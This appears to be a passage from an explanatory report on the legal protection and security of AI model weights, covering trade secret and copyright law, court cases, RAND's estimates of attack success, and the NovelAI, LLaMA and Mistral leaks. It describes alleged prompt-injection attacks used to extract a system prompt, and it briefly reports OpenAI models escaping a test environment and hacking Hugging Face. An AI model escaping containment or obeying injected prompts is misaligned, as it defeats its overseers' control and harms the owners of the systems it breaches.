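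The experts disagreed about whether strict security measures were worth the burden. Those who wanted them generally accepted that the burden was heavy, and those who stressed the burden generally accepted that the threat was real. People from traditional cybersecurity doubted the value of soundproofing and shielded rooms, which people from intelligence work generally considered essential.

Compartmentalisation is hard in AI research because good results often come from combining ideas about data, architecture and hardware. A researcher who can't see a neighbouring team's results may repeat an expensive experiment that has already failed. Small compartments also make the company more dependent on the people inside them. If only three people understand a technique and one resigns, the company loses a third of its experts on it.

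### What the law lets a leaver take

Courts in the United States and Britain let former employees use their general skill and experience in a new job, but not their former employer's trade secrets. In the English case *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), a sales manager left a poultry company and started a competitor that sold fresh chickens from vans in the same area. He knew the old company's customers, routes and prices. The Court of Appeal let him use that knowledge, because after the job ends an employee's basic duty of confidence covers only trade secrets and equally sensitive information.

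By the same reasoning, an AI researcher may take the ability to notice that a training run is going wrong to a new job. The exact mix of data for an unreleased model is much more likely to be a secret. Knowledge of which approaches failed is harder to classify. American law can protect it as a trade secret, but a researcher is unlikely to repeat a failed experiment at a new company to avoid using it.

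Some employers avoid the problem with a non-compete clause, which bars a departing employee from working for competitors for a time. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has refused to enforce such clauses against ordinary employees since 1872. There are a few exceptions, mainly for people who sell a business. Since 2024, state law has also declared the clauses void regardless of where the employee signed them. Californian courts also refuse to stop someone from joining a rival on the grounds that they would inevitably use the old employer's secrets there. A researcher can therefore move to a competitor immediately, but confidentiality agreements remain valid, so they must still keep the former employer's secrets.

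The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law in the United States, tried to do something similar nationwide. In April 2024 it issued a rule that would have banned most non-compete clauses, and it estimated that about 30 million workers had one. A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule that August, before it took effect. In September 2025 the commission dropped its appeal and shifted to pursuing individual employers, which left the states to decide whether to allow non-competes in general.

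British courts enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect a legitimate business interest. British employers also use "garden leave", a long notice period during which the leaver receives full pay but stays away from work and can't start the new job. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, was keeping some departing staff away from competitors for up to a year while paying them. Later that year, the British government asked for views on limiting or banning non-compete clauses.

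A paid year at home gives the company's secrets time to lose value. If methods keep improving at the rate RAND estimates, the computing needed for a given result falls by about 40% in six months and about 65% in a year. By then, some of what the leaver knew will be out of date, or competitors will have discovered it themselves. But the delay also keeps a skilled researcher out of the field, and the company pays a salary for no work. Under California's rule, companies lose some secrets but can hire experienced people from their rivals immediately.

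### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied files instead of relying on memory. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence showed that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. They described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The 2024 indictment alleged that he pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking app on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid detection.

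While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. His lawyers argued that he had never used them, passed them on or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Law, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, 2026).

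In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not offered enough evidence of this, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the theft convictions. MLex, a legal news service, quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

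Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October, Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

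That month the US State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, an investor in Chinese start-ups. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the department accused them of taking part in or supporting significant theft of trade secrets. No court has tried the four MiraclePlus entities on that accusation. The article also describes Ding as convicted of economic espionage, but the jury's verdict on that charge no longer stands.

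The case shows that an engineer who copies files can go to prison even without evidence that anyone used them. It is weaker as a deterrent, because nearly four years passed between the first upload and the verdict and the sentence was short compared with the maximum.

### Xuechen Li, xAI and OpenAI

Xuechen Li was one of the first engineers at Elon Musk's xAI. In August 2025 xAI sued him, claiming he had stolen secrets about its chatbot, Grok, to take to OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that the complaint alleges Li sold about $7 million of company stock, quit three days later, and then admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present.

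These are xAI's allegations. At a hearing on September 2, Li's lawyer accepted that the court would issue a temporary restraining order, a short-term order that limits what someone may do until the judge has heard more evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that the lawyer objected to parts of the order because they could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case. Judge Rita Lin issued a modified version that day. The order does not establish that Li took anything.

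Later that month xAI also sued OpenAI, over eight employees who had moved there at around the same time. Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. According to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*, xAI alleged that two of the employees stole source code while talking to an OpenAI recruiter, but it did not allege that the recruiter had told them to. Lin let xAI try again but refused a six-month pause to look for evidence. She wrote that xAI should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

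The revised complaint focused on Li, and Lin dismissed it on June 15, this time without allowing xAI to file again. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed any. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her ruling that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. Lin was deciding whether xAI had alleged enough for a case against OpenAI, so she did not decide whether employees took secrets or resolve xAI's separate claims against Li.

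If the case had continued, xAI would probably have struggled to prove that OpenAI used anything. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden asks how a company could show that one stolen file or method had affected a rival's model, particularly before a court has ordered the rival to hand over documents. The weights would not contain a recognisable copy of a training technique, and the rival could say that its own researchers had thought of the technique.

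An employer therefore has a better chance against a former employee who copied files than against the company that hired that person. The former employer still needs evidence of the copying. Google's systems had recorded Ding's uploads, and prosecutors could show a jury more than a hundred of the documents. An engineer who had only remembered the most useful ideas in those documents would have left no such record.

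## What rights does the law give over a trained model?

The jury that convicted Linwei Ding applied trade secret law, which is also the best legal protection a company has for its models' weights. Lawmakers have not created a property right specifically for weights, so companies have to rely on rights designed for other things. Trade secret law protects weights only while they stay secret, and it is doubtful whether copyright protects them at all.

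### Trade secrets

American federal law defines a trade secret in section 1839(3) of title 18. Almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify, including computer programs, however the owner stores it. The U.S. Code (2011) already listed these kinds of information, but only the government could bring cases under that law until 2016, when companies gained the right to sue.

The information must also meet three requirements, set out in the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a standard instruction for juries in California and other western states. It must actually be secret, meaning that people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. And it must have economic value because it is secret.

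The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets nearly the same test. Information is a trade secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it or have easy access to it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The weights of a model that a company sells only through an API should pass both tests. Outsiders can't see the weights, and a competitor would save hundreds of millions of dollars by having them. The company doesn't need to register anything, and the right has no expiry date. A trade secret also needs no human author, so it doesn't matter that a computer calculated the weights.

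Neither law lists the measures that count as reasonable. Lawyers quoted in Mayer Brown's *Trade Secrets Emerge as Path for Cos. to Protect AI Works* recommend restricting access to AI systems, monitoring their use, and including confidentiality in the terms that users accept. For a file of weights, a court would probably also look for encryption, access limited to a few people, and signed confidentiality agreements. A company that let all its staff copy the file without logging the copies would have a weak claim, even if the model had been expensive to train.

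The measures a company takes to protect a trade secret don't have to be perfect. In 1969 someone hired two photographers to fly over a half-built DuPont chemical plant in Texas, where a secret process was visible from the air because the roof wasn't finished. A federal appeals court ruled in 1970 that DuPont could sue the photographers, and that it would be unreasonable to expect the company to put a temporary roof over the whole site. By the same reasoning, an AI company shouldn't lose its claim just because a foreign intelligence service got past its defences.

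### What trade secret law allows

A competitor may lawfully obtain the same secret. The U.S. Code (2021) counts theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy as "improper means" of getting information, but not independent derivation or reverse engineering (examining a product to find out how it works). *C. Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of the American Bar Association's handbook on economic espionage, describes reverse engineering as uniformly accepted, even when the product was built using trade secrets. The EU directive likewise allows anyone to study or take apart a product that is on public sale or that they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid legal duty not to.

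Lawmakers give trade secrets weaker protection than patents because the public gets less from a trade secret. An inventor who wants a patent must publish the invention, and in return can stop others from using it for about 20 years, even if they thought of it independently. The owner of a trade secret publishes nothing, so the law stops others from taking the secret dishonestly but lets them develop the same thing themselves.

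Independent derivation matters little for the weights. Training starts from random numbers, so two companies that used identical data and code but different starting numbers would finish with different weights. If a competitor has the same trillion numbers, it must have copied them. But the competitor is free to train a different model that answers questions just as well. It may also discover the same training technique independently, so trade secrecy protects algorithmic insights less well than it protects the weights.

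An owner who publishes information loses trade secret protection for it. A company that releases an open-weight model can no longer claim that the model's weights are secret, although it can still keep the training data and code secret. A thief who publishes someone else's secret has to pay for the damage, but the payment doesn't make the information secret again.

### Is it improper to learn from a model's answers?

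If asking a model questions counts as reverse engineering, trade secret law does not protect the model's owner from a customer who does it on a vast scale. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) predicted that one lawsuit would test this. OpenEvidence, an American company whose AI answers doctors' medical questions, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, on February 26, 2025.

OpenEvidence alleged in its complaint that Pathway had used stolen credentials to get into the service and then carried out dozens of "prompt injection" attacks. These are inputs written to make a model ignore its instructions, for example by telling it to repeat its rules. Pathway allegedly wanted the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model before any user's question. The case therefore concerned roughly a page of text, not the model's weights.

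Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case in June 2025. According to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, Pathway argued that prompt injection through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering, and that the system prompt couldn't be secret if anyone could get it by asking. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* compares this to the rule for hardware, whose design stops being secret once people can buy the product and take it apart.

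The court never ruled on the argument. OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret and copyright claims in August and kept others, including breach of contract. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the whole case in October, after another competitor, Doximity, had bought Pathway. OpenEvidence was already suing Doximity over similar alleged conduct, including claims that Doximity's executives and staff had posed as doctors.

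That second case didn't settle the question either. *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence again dropped its trade secret claim and relied on contract, unjust enrichment and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. In January 2026 Judge Richard Stearns let those claims and Doximity's counterclaims go ahead. The companies settled in October, while still exchanging evidence. Doximity denied everything, and no court decided who was right. OpenEvidence presumably doubted that its trade secret claim would succeed, though it may also have wanted to avoid describing its secrets in court.

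Legal commentators disagree about whether such a claim would succeed. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) accepts that what a model outputs to an ordinary user who logs in legitimately may well be "readily ascertainable", and so not secret. It adds that a court could still call the technique improper, which would preserve the secret. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit*, notes that the meaning of both terms can depend on context. Using false credentials would matter because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. Asking odd questions as a paying customer under one's own name is much harder to fit into that definition.

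The closest decided case involves Compulife, an American company that had a database of life insurance prices and let the public look up quotes one at a time on a website. A hacker working for competitors used a program to collect more than 43 million quotes. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that collecting so many could be improper even though each quote was public, and in 2024 it upheld a judgment for Compulife.

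Someone who trains a model on another model's answers may also use a program to collect millions of them, so an AI company could cite the Compulife case. But Compulife's secret was the collection of quotes, and the hacker copied a large part of it. Someone who trains on a model's answers doesn't copy its weights and ends up with different ones. The AI company would have to name the secret that the answers revealed, and a general ability to answer questions is probably too vague. The ruling also binds only federal courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and the leading AI companies have their headquarters elsewhere.

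### Can anyone be the author of the weights?

Copyright would be more convenient in one respect, because it doesn't depend on secrecy. A novel stays protected after millions of people have read it. But American copyright requires a human author.

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested this rule by trying to register a picture with his AI system named as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused, and the courts agreed. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026. That leaves the rule in place. Because Thaler said that no human had created the picture, his case didn't establish how much a person must contribute to a work that a computer finishes.

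A company could argue that its engineers contributed a great deal to the weights, because they wrote the training code, chose the data, designed the model's layers and decided which answers to reward. American law defines a computer program as a set of statements or instructions used in a computer to bring about a certain result, and the weights arguably fit that description. Copyright also covers the ones and zeros that a compiler produces when it translates a programmer's code for the computer, even though no programmer typed them.

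Training a model differs from compiling a program, though. A compiler translates what a programmer wrote, so its output still contains the programmer's expression. Training calculates each weight by reducing prediction errors, and engineers neither choose the numbers nor know them in advance. The engineers' creative choices went into the method, and American copyright doesn't cover methods.

The cost of training also does not give a company copyright in a model. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a telephone company had no copyright in its alphabetical list of customers, however much work it had put in, because the list lacked creativity. Under that ruling, the estimated $490 million that xAI spent training Grok 4 would not support a copyright claim.

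The arguments against copyright in a trained model therefore seem stronger in the United States, though a court could decide otherwise if engineers had shaped the model closely through fine-tuning. Copyright clearly covers the code that people wrote to train and run the model. But the human-authorship rule applies to code as well as pictures, so copyright may not cover code written by a model, and Anthropic says its models now write much of the company's code.

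An unusual British rule might help a company claim copyright in its model. Under a 1988 law, if a computer generates a work without a human author, the author is whoever made the arrangements necessary to create it, and the copyright lasts 50 years. A company that trained a model in Britain could argue that it made those arrangements, but it would still have to persuade a court that a list of weights is an original literary work. In December 2024 the government asked for views on abolishing the rule.

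### Do the weights contain other people's work?

In most copyright cases about AI, authors and publishers are suing developers. These cases still matter to a developer's own claim because the judges have to decide what the weights are. Two courts reached very different answers in November 2025.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. Getty gave up its main claim during the case because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that this left the question of whether Stability had imported or dealt in an "infringing copy". Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in Britain would have infringed Getty's copyright.

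Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this on November 4. She accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy in principle, but held that Stable Diffusion wasn't one because it did not store any of the photographs. She described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025). Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that both sides agreed the weights held no visual information from the training images. The judge therefore did not have to investigate whether a model can memorise a picture, and the ruling gives little guidance on a model that does.

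Getty received permission to appeal on the argument that an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy. The judge who granted permission said the point could have far-reaching effects for AI models and software generally (Tobitt, 2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal the following year.

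GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, showed that ChatGPT could produce the lyrics of well-known German songs in reply to simple prompts. On November 11 the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics, and that memorising them was itself an act of copying. The lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model and thus embodied", according to the translation in Mondaq's *Munich Court Finds Copyright Infringement of Song Lyrics Memorised by ChatGPT*.

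According to Hogan Lovells, the court considered it irrelevant that the model stores probability values and not text, and it ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany. EU law lets companies copy works to analyse them, under an exception known as text and data mining. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the court applied this exception to preparing the training data but not to the training itself.

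The legal researcher Jakub Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that this reasoning stretches the meaning of "reproduction" too far and undermines the purpose of the exception. OpenAI appealed, and the case was still open in July 2026, when the same court largely sided with GEMA against the AI music company Suno. This second judgment concerned six songs and was not yet final, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026) on the German music site laut.de.

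The London and Munich rulings conflict less than they seem to. A model can memorise a few texts that appear thousands of times in its training data and keep only general patterns from the rest. If both courts are right about their own facts, only some models' weights contain copies, and the way to find out which is to test the models' output.

Both views cause problems for a company that wants copyright in its weights. If the weights are only the product of learned patterns, as in the London case, they are hard to describe as the expression of the company's engineers. If they contain song lyrics, as in Munich, the company needs the songwriters' permission to keep copies of its own file. American law also denies copyright to any part of a work that uses someone else's material unlawfully. The weights can still be a trade secret, because a secret file can contain material that infringes copyright.

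### Patents and the database right

A patent covers an invention, such as a way of training a model, not the resulting list of numbers. The inventor also has to be human. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), the American appeals court for patents held that applying established machine learning methods to a new kind of data is not enough to get a patent. To patent a better training method, a company has to describe it publicly, and it would then have to find out whether competitors were using it inside their own data centres. Most companies would do better to keep the method secret. Google patented a version of the transformer in 2019, but competitors have built transformer models since then without a known lawsuit over the patent.

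The EU database right lasts 15 years and protects a substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting data. It applies only to collections of independent items that users can look up individually. A single weight means nothing without the others, so a model almost certainly fails this condition. The EU's Court of Justice also ruled in 2004, in a dispute over horse-racing data, that money spent creating data doesn't count towards that investment, and training creates the weights. A carefully assembled set of training data is more likely to qualify. However, the right is available only to makers based in the EU, which excludes most American and Chinese developers.

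### One model in three situations

Suppose a California company sells access to a model only through an API. Forty of its engineers can read the weights. All of them have signed confidentiality agreements, and the company logs every time someone opens the weights file.

Trade secret law works best when an engineer copies the weights and takes them to a new job. The engineer has broken a duty of secrecy, the company has logs of the copying, and it can ask a judge to forbid any use of the file and to award damages. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the judge can raise the damages to as much as three times the ordinary amount. In extraordinary circumstances, the judge can also order the authorities to seize the file before the engineer hears of the case. Prosecutors may bring criminal charges.

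The new employer is liable if it took or used the file and had reason to know where it came from. In Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, the litigator Sarah Tishler makes the same point about xAI's failed case, saying that xAI needed to show OpenAI had received and used its secrets. Receipt and use should be easier to prove with weights than with ideas, because if a court orders the new employer to hand over its model, an expert can compare its weights with those in the original file.

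Suppose someone posts the file on the internet, and a stranger who never promised the company anything downloads it. American law still makes it unlawful to acquire a secret that one has reason to know was stolen, so someone who downloads the file on the first day, from a page where the leak was announced, could be liable. The law also covers secrets disclosed by accident. If the company's engineer had posted the file by mistake, someone who learned of the mistake before relying on the file could not freely use it.

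The company's position gets worse as the copies spread. In 1999 a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs appeared online, and the industry body that licensed the encryption sued people who had reposted it. A California appeals court lifted an injunction against one of them in 2004, because the program had spread so widely before the injunction was issued that the information was probably no longer secret. The court added that a brief or obscure posting doesn't necessarily destroy a secret. The company therefore has a strong reason to get the file taken down within hours.

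Copyright would help most here, because it would bind every downloader even after the weights were no longer secret. American copyright law, unlike trade secret law, also has a quick procedure for removing material from websites. A site that takes down a file after a proper notice is protected from liability for hosting it, so most sites comply. If courts decide that weights have no author, the company could use the procedure only for the code and documents that leaked with them.

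In the third situation, a customer sends the model ten million questions and trains a smaller model on its answers, without taking the original model's file. The company's trade secret claim would depend on how the customer got the answers. It is reasonably strong if the customer opened hundreds of accounts under false names after the company had blocked their real account, and weak if the customer paid under a real name and stayed within the usage limits.

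Copyright offers little help against this customer. The answers mostly have no human author, so the company would struggle to claim copyright in them. Under the London judgment's reasoning, a model trained on the answers is also not a copy of them unless it stores them. The company would probably have to rely on the contract the customer accepted and, if the customer got around a block, on laws against unauthorised computer access. Stearns let both kinds of claim go ahead against Doximity.

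### When the government restricts the owner

All these rights let a company stop other people from using its model, but they don't guarantee that the company may use or sell it. The US government can restrict the model's use or sale through export controls, which let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad.

In January 2025, the department issued a rule that would have applied these controls directly to weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send unpublished weights to most countries if training the model had taken more than 10²⁶ calculations. GPT-6 Astra, at an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶, would have been well over the limit. The rule exempted open-weight models because export controls generally don't apply to information anyone can download. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration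 announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

A year later, on June 12, 2026, the department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this and a June executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to leading models. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's analysis concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. During the 19-day withdrawal, Anthropic still owned the weights and could have sued anyone who stole them, but it could not sell access to the two models.

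## How are model files stolen or leaked?

A thief can get a model's weights by breaking into the computers that hold them, by recruiting someone with access, or by going through another company that handles the file. RAND's 2024 study of weight security lists 38 methods in nine categories, and attackers had already used the vast majority of them against other computer systems. The three best-known leaks of AI models took less effort, and in two of them the owner had already given the file to outsiders.

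### What different attackers can do

RAND sorts attackers into five classes, from an amateur with $1,000 to a top-priority state operation with up to $1 billion, and uses the same classes in its later work on algorithmic insights. It puts insiders in the same class as criminal groups of about ten people, because insiders have less money and skill but already have access to the company's systems. It thinks the leading countries can each run more than 100 operations a year with ordinary state teams, but give top priority to only a few, which can involve 1,000 people and last for years.

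RAND then estimated each class's chance of succeeding with each method in a single operation. The table gives one method from each category.

| Category | Example | Amateur | Lone professional | Criminals or insider | State team | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Using a known flaw in software that nobody has updated | 40–60% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
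| Misusing logins | Tricking staff into giving access | 40–60% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Breaking the access controls | Finding a flaw in the code that checks who may enter | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Going around the access controls | Finding another, less secure copy of the data | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Attacks specific to AI | Giving a model input that makes its software run the attacker's code | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 60–80% | 60–80% |
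| Spying on data or networks | Tapping communications | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Physical entry | Planting a small device on the premises | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% | 60–80% | 60–80% |
| Supply chain | Tampering with a service or equipment the company uses | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Recruiting people | Bribing an employee | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |

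An attack counts as successful here if it gets the attacker closer to the weights. Tricking an engineer out of a useful password is enough, even if reaching the file takes several more steps. RAND also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only standard security, so the chances of success should be lower at an AI developer that has invested in stronger security.

On the other hand, each figure is for one operation, and a company may face many. If 20 amateurs each had a 10% chance and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be:

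1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The real probability would probably be lower, because a defence that stops one amateur will often stop the others.

Amateurs are most likely to succeed against careless companies. RAND gave them a 40–60% chance of success with only three of the 38 methods, which rely on outdated software, gullible staff and exposed login details. Professionals use these weaknesses too. One breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, even though a fix had been available for more than two years.

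RAND estimated that a top-priority state operation would have a better than 80% chance of success with 20 of the methods. One of them is getting an agent hired by the company, which RAND gave criminals no more than a 20% chance of doing successfully. It put the state operation's chance of success with an armed break-in at 60–80%.

### How reliable are these estimates?

The figures summarise expert opinion from 2024. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere, and most of them commented on fewer than half of the methods. If an expert called a method infeasible for a class of attacker, but such attackers were known to have used it, RAND overruled the expert.

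The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the serious risk from insiders. They disagreed more about what states can do. Opinions varied especially widely on side-channel attacks, which use clues such as a computer's electromagnetic emissions to reveal what it is processing. They also varied on whether attackers have large stocks of software flaws that nobody else has discovered. Most experts agreed that the estimates for attacks specific to AI were very uncertain.

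RAND thought its figures might well be too low, partly because many attacks never become public. The figures also assume a foreign attacker, and a company would find it harder to protect its weights from its own government.

RAND's 2026 work on algorithmic insights supplements its 2024 study. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were more worried about tampering with the open-source software that AI developers build on. They considered it feasible even for amateurs, whereas in 2024 RAND gave amateurs at most a 20% chance of succeeding with the closest equivalent attack. The change may reflect a growing threat, but the newer ratings concern the theft of ideas, and the team calculated them differently, from yes-or-no votes.

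There is evidence that AI systems can themselves break into servers that store models. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models.

### NovelAI, LLaMA and Mistral

NovelAI, an American subscription service, launched an anime-style image generator in October 2022. Customers used the model through a website, so only the company had legitimate access to the weights. Three days after the launch, an intruder got into the company's code repositories. The source code and weights soon circulated as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous forum. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of it to each other, so the owner can't stop the sharing by closing one server.

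NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, responded to the breach with copyright complaints. A Hugging Face discussion, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, quotes one that Anlatan sent to Google about leaked weights on Google Drive. The code-sharing site GitHub (2022) lists another under November 30, nearly eight weeks after the breach. A company can send such notices without first proving in court that copyright covers weights.

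By then hobbyists were merging the leaked weights with those of other models, for example by averaging them. The merged models spread under new names, and many popular anime models of the next few years descended from NovelAI's. The company had built its model by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download, so it lost exclusive use only of its fine-tuning. It stayed in business and released a successor about a year later.

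Meta lost control of its LLaMA language model without a break-in. It announced the model in four sizes in February 2023 and let researchers apply to download the weights for non-commercial use. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that a torrent appeared on 4chan on March 3, about a week after Meta began taking applications, and calls it the first public leak of a major technology company's confidential model. The largest version's 65 billion weights take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the smallest version takes up about 14 gigabytes. Some forum members said they were running LLaMA on their own computers.

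Nobody has publicly established who posted Meta's model files, though an approved researcher is the obvious possibility. Meta kept accepting applications for access and sent GitHub a copyright notice about a program that helped people download the weights.

In a US Senate letter (2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, how many researchers had received the weights, what safeguards Meta had used, and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead. The senators put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. They had a point, because a file sent to many outsiders stays secret only if every one of them protects it.

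Meta wasn't selling LLaMA, so it lost no sales to the leak. But it could no longer control who used the model, including people who wanted it for spam or fraud. In July 2023 it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most companies to use commercially. The leak may have encouraged this decision, but Meta already had a long record of publishing its AI research.

The French company Mistral had a similar problem in January 2024, when an unknown user posted a model called Miqu online. The Decoder reports that Miqu attracted attention after appearing on 4chan, because in most early tests it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best openly available model. On one benchmark it beat every model except GPT-4.

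Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that the leaked model was Mistral's. According to VentureBeat, he blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The customer had a legitimate copy of the weights, which Mistral had compressed by rounding the numbers and marked with a watermark, a hidden sign of ownership. Mensch described it as an old model that Mistral had distributed quite openly. Mistral had trained it from Meta's Llama 2, so its weights were partly Meta's work.

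Mistral did not force the file offline. Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that whoever posted it might consider crediting the company. He had an interest in playing down the leak, but Mistral already had newer models to sell. RAND counts the LLaMA leak as a definite case of one of the most capable models of its time being leaked, and the Mistral leak as an arguable case.

### Has anyone stolen a leading model since?

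As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading model's weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The closest recent case involves Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs and fine-tunes models for more than 10,000 customers.

*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions by criminals. On October 6, Fireworks discovered that someone had taken account information and secrets, such as the keys that let one program use another. On October 23, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day they used the provider to reach those machines. Fireworks initially found no sign that the intruders had reached models or datasets, but on November 9 it said they had.

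The intruders gained access to some customers' weights. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) describes these weights as incomplete, while *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes them as unfinished. The difference matters because a model whose training stopped early may still work fairly well, while a file with half its weights missing is close to useless. Neither report names the customers or their models.

The criminals may have wanted access to the models rather than the weights. 杨 describes the attack as "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to AI services and resell it, leaving the victim with the bill. The weights stay on the provider's servers. 林 cites research by Google's security teams that put the cost to the victim at up to $100,000 a day.

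The lack of a confirmed theft from a leading company is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a company may not notice that its model has been copied. RAND reports that most intrusions by sophisticated groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became well known because someone posted the models publicly, but an intelligence service would have good reason to keep its copy secret.

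### Incidents that people confuse with weight theft

News reports often use "leak" and "model theft" for incidents in which nobody obtained any weights. Anthropic had two of these in the spring of 2026. In March, a packaging error caused it to publish about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming assistant. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms and Major Source Code Leak* (2026) describes both this and Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms had used large networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities.

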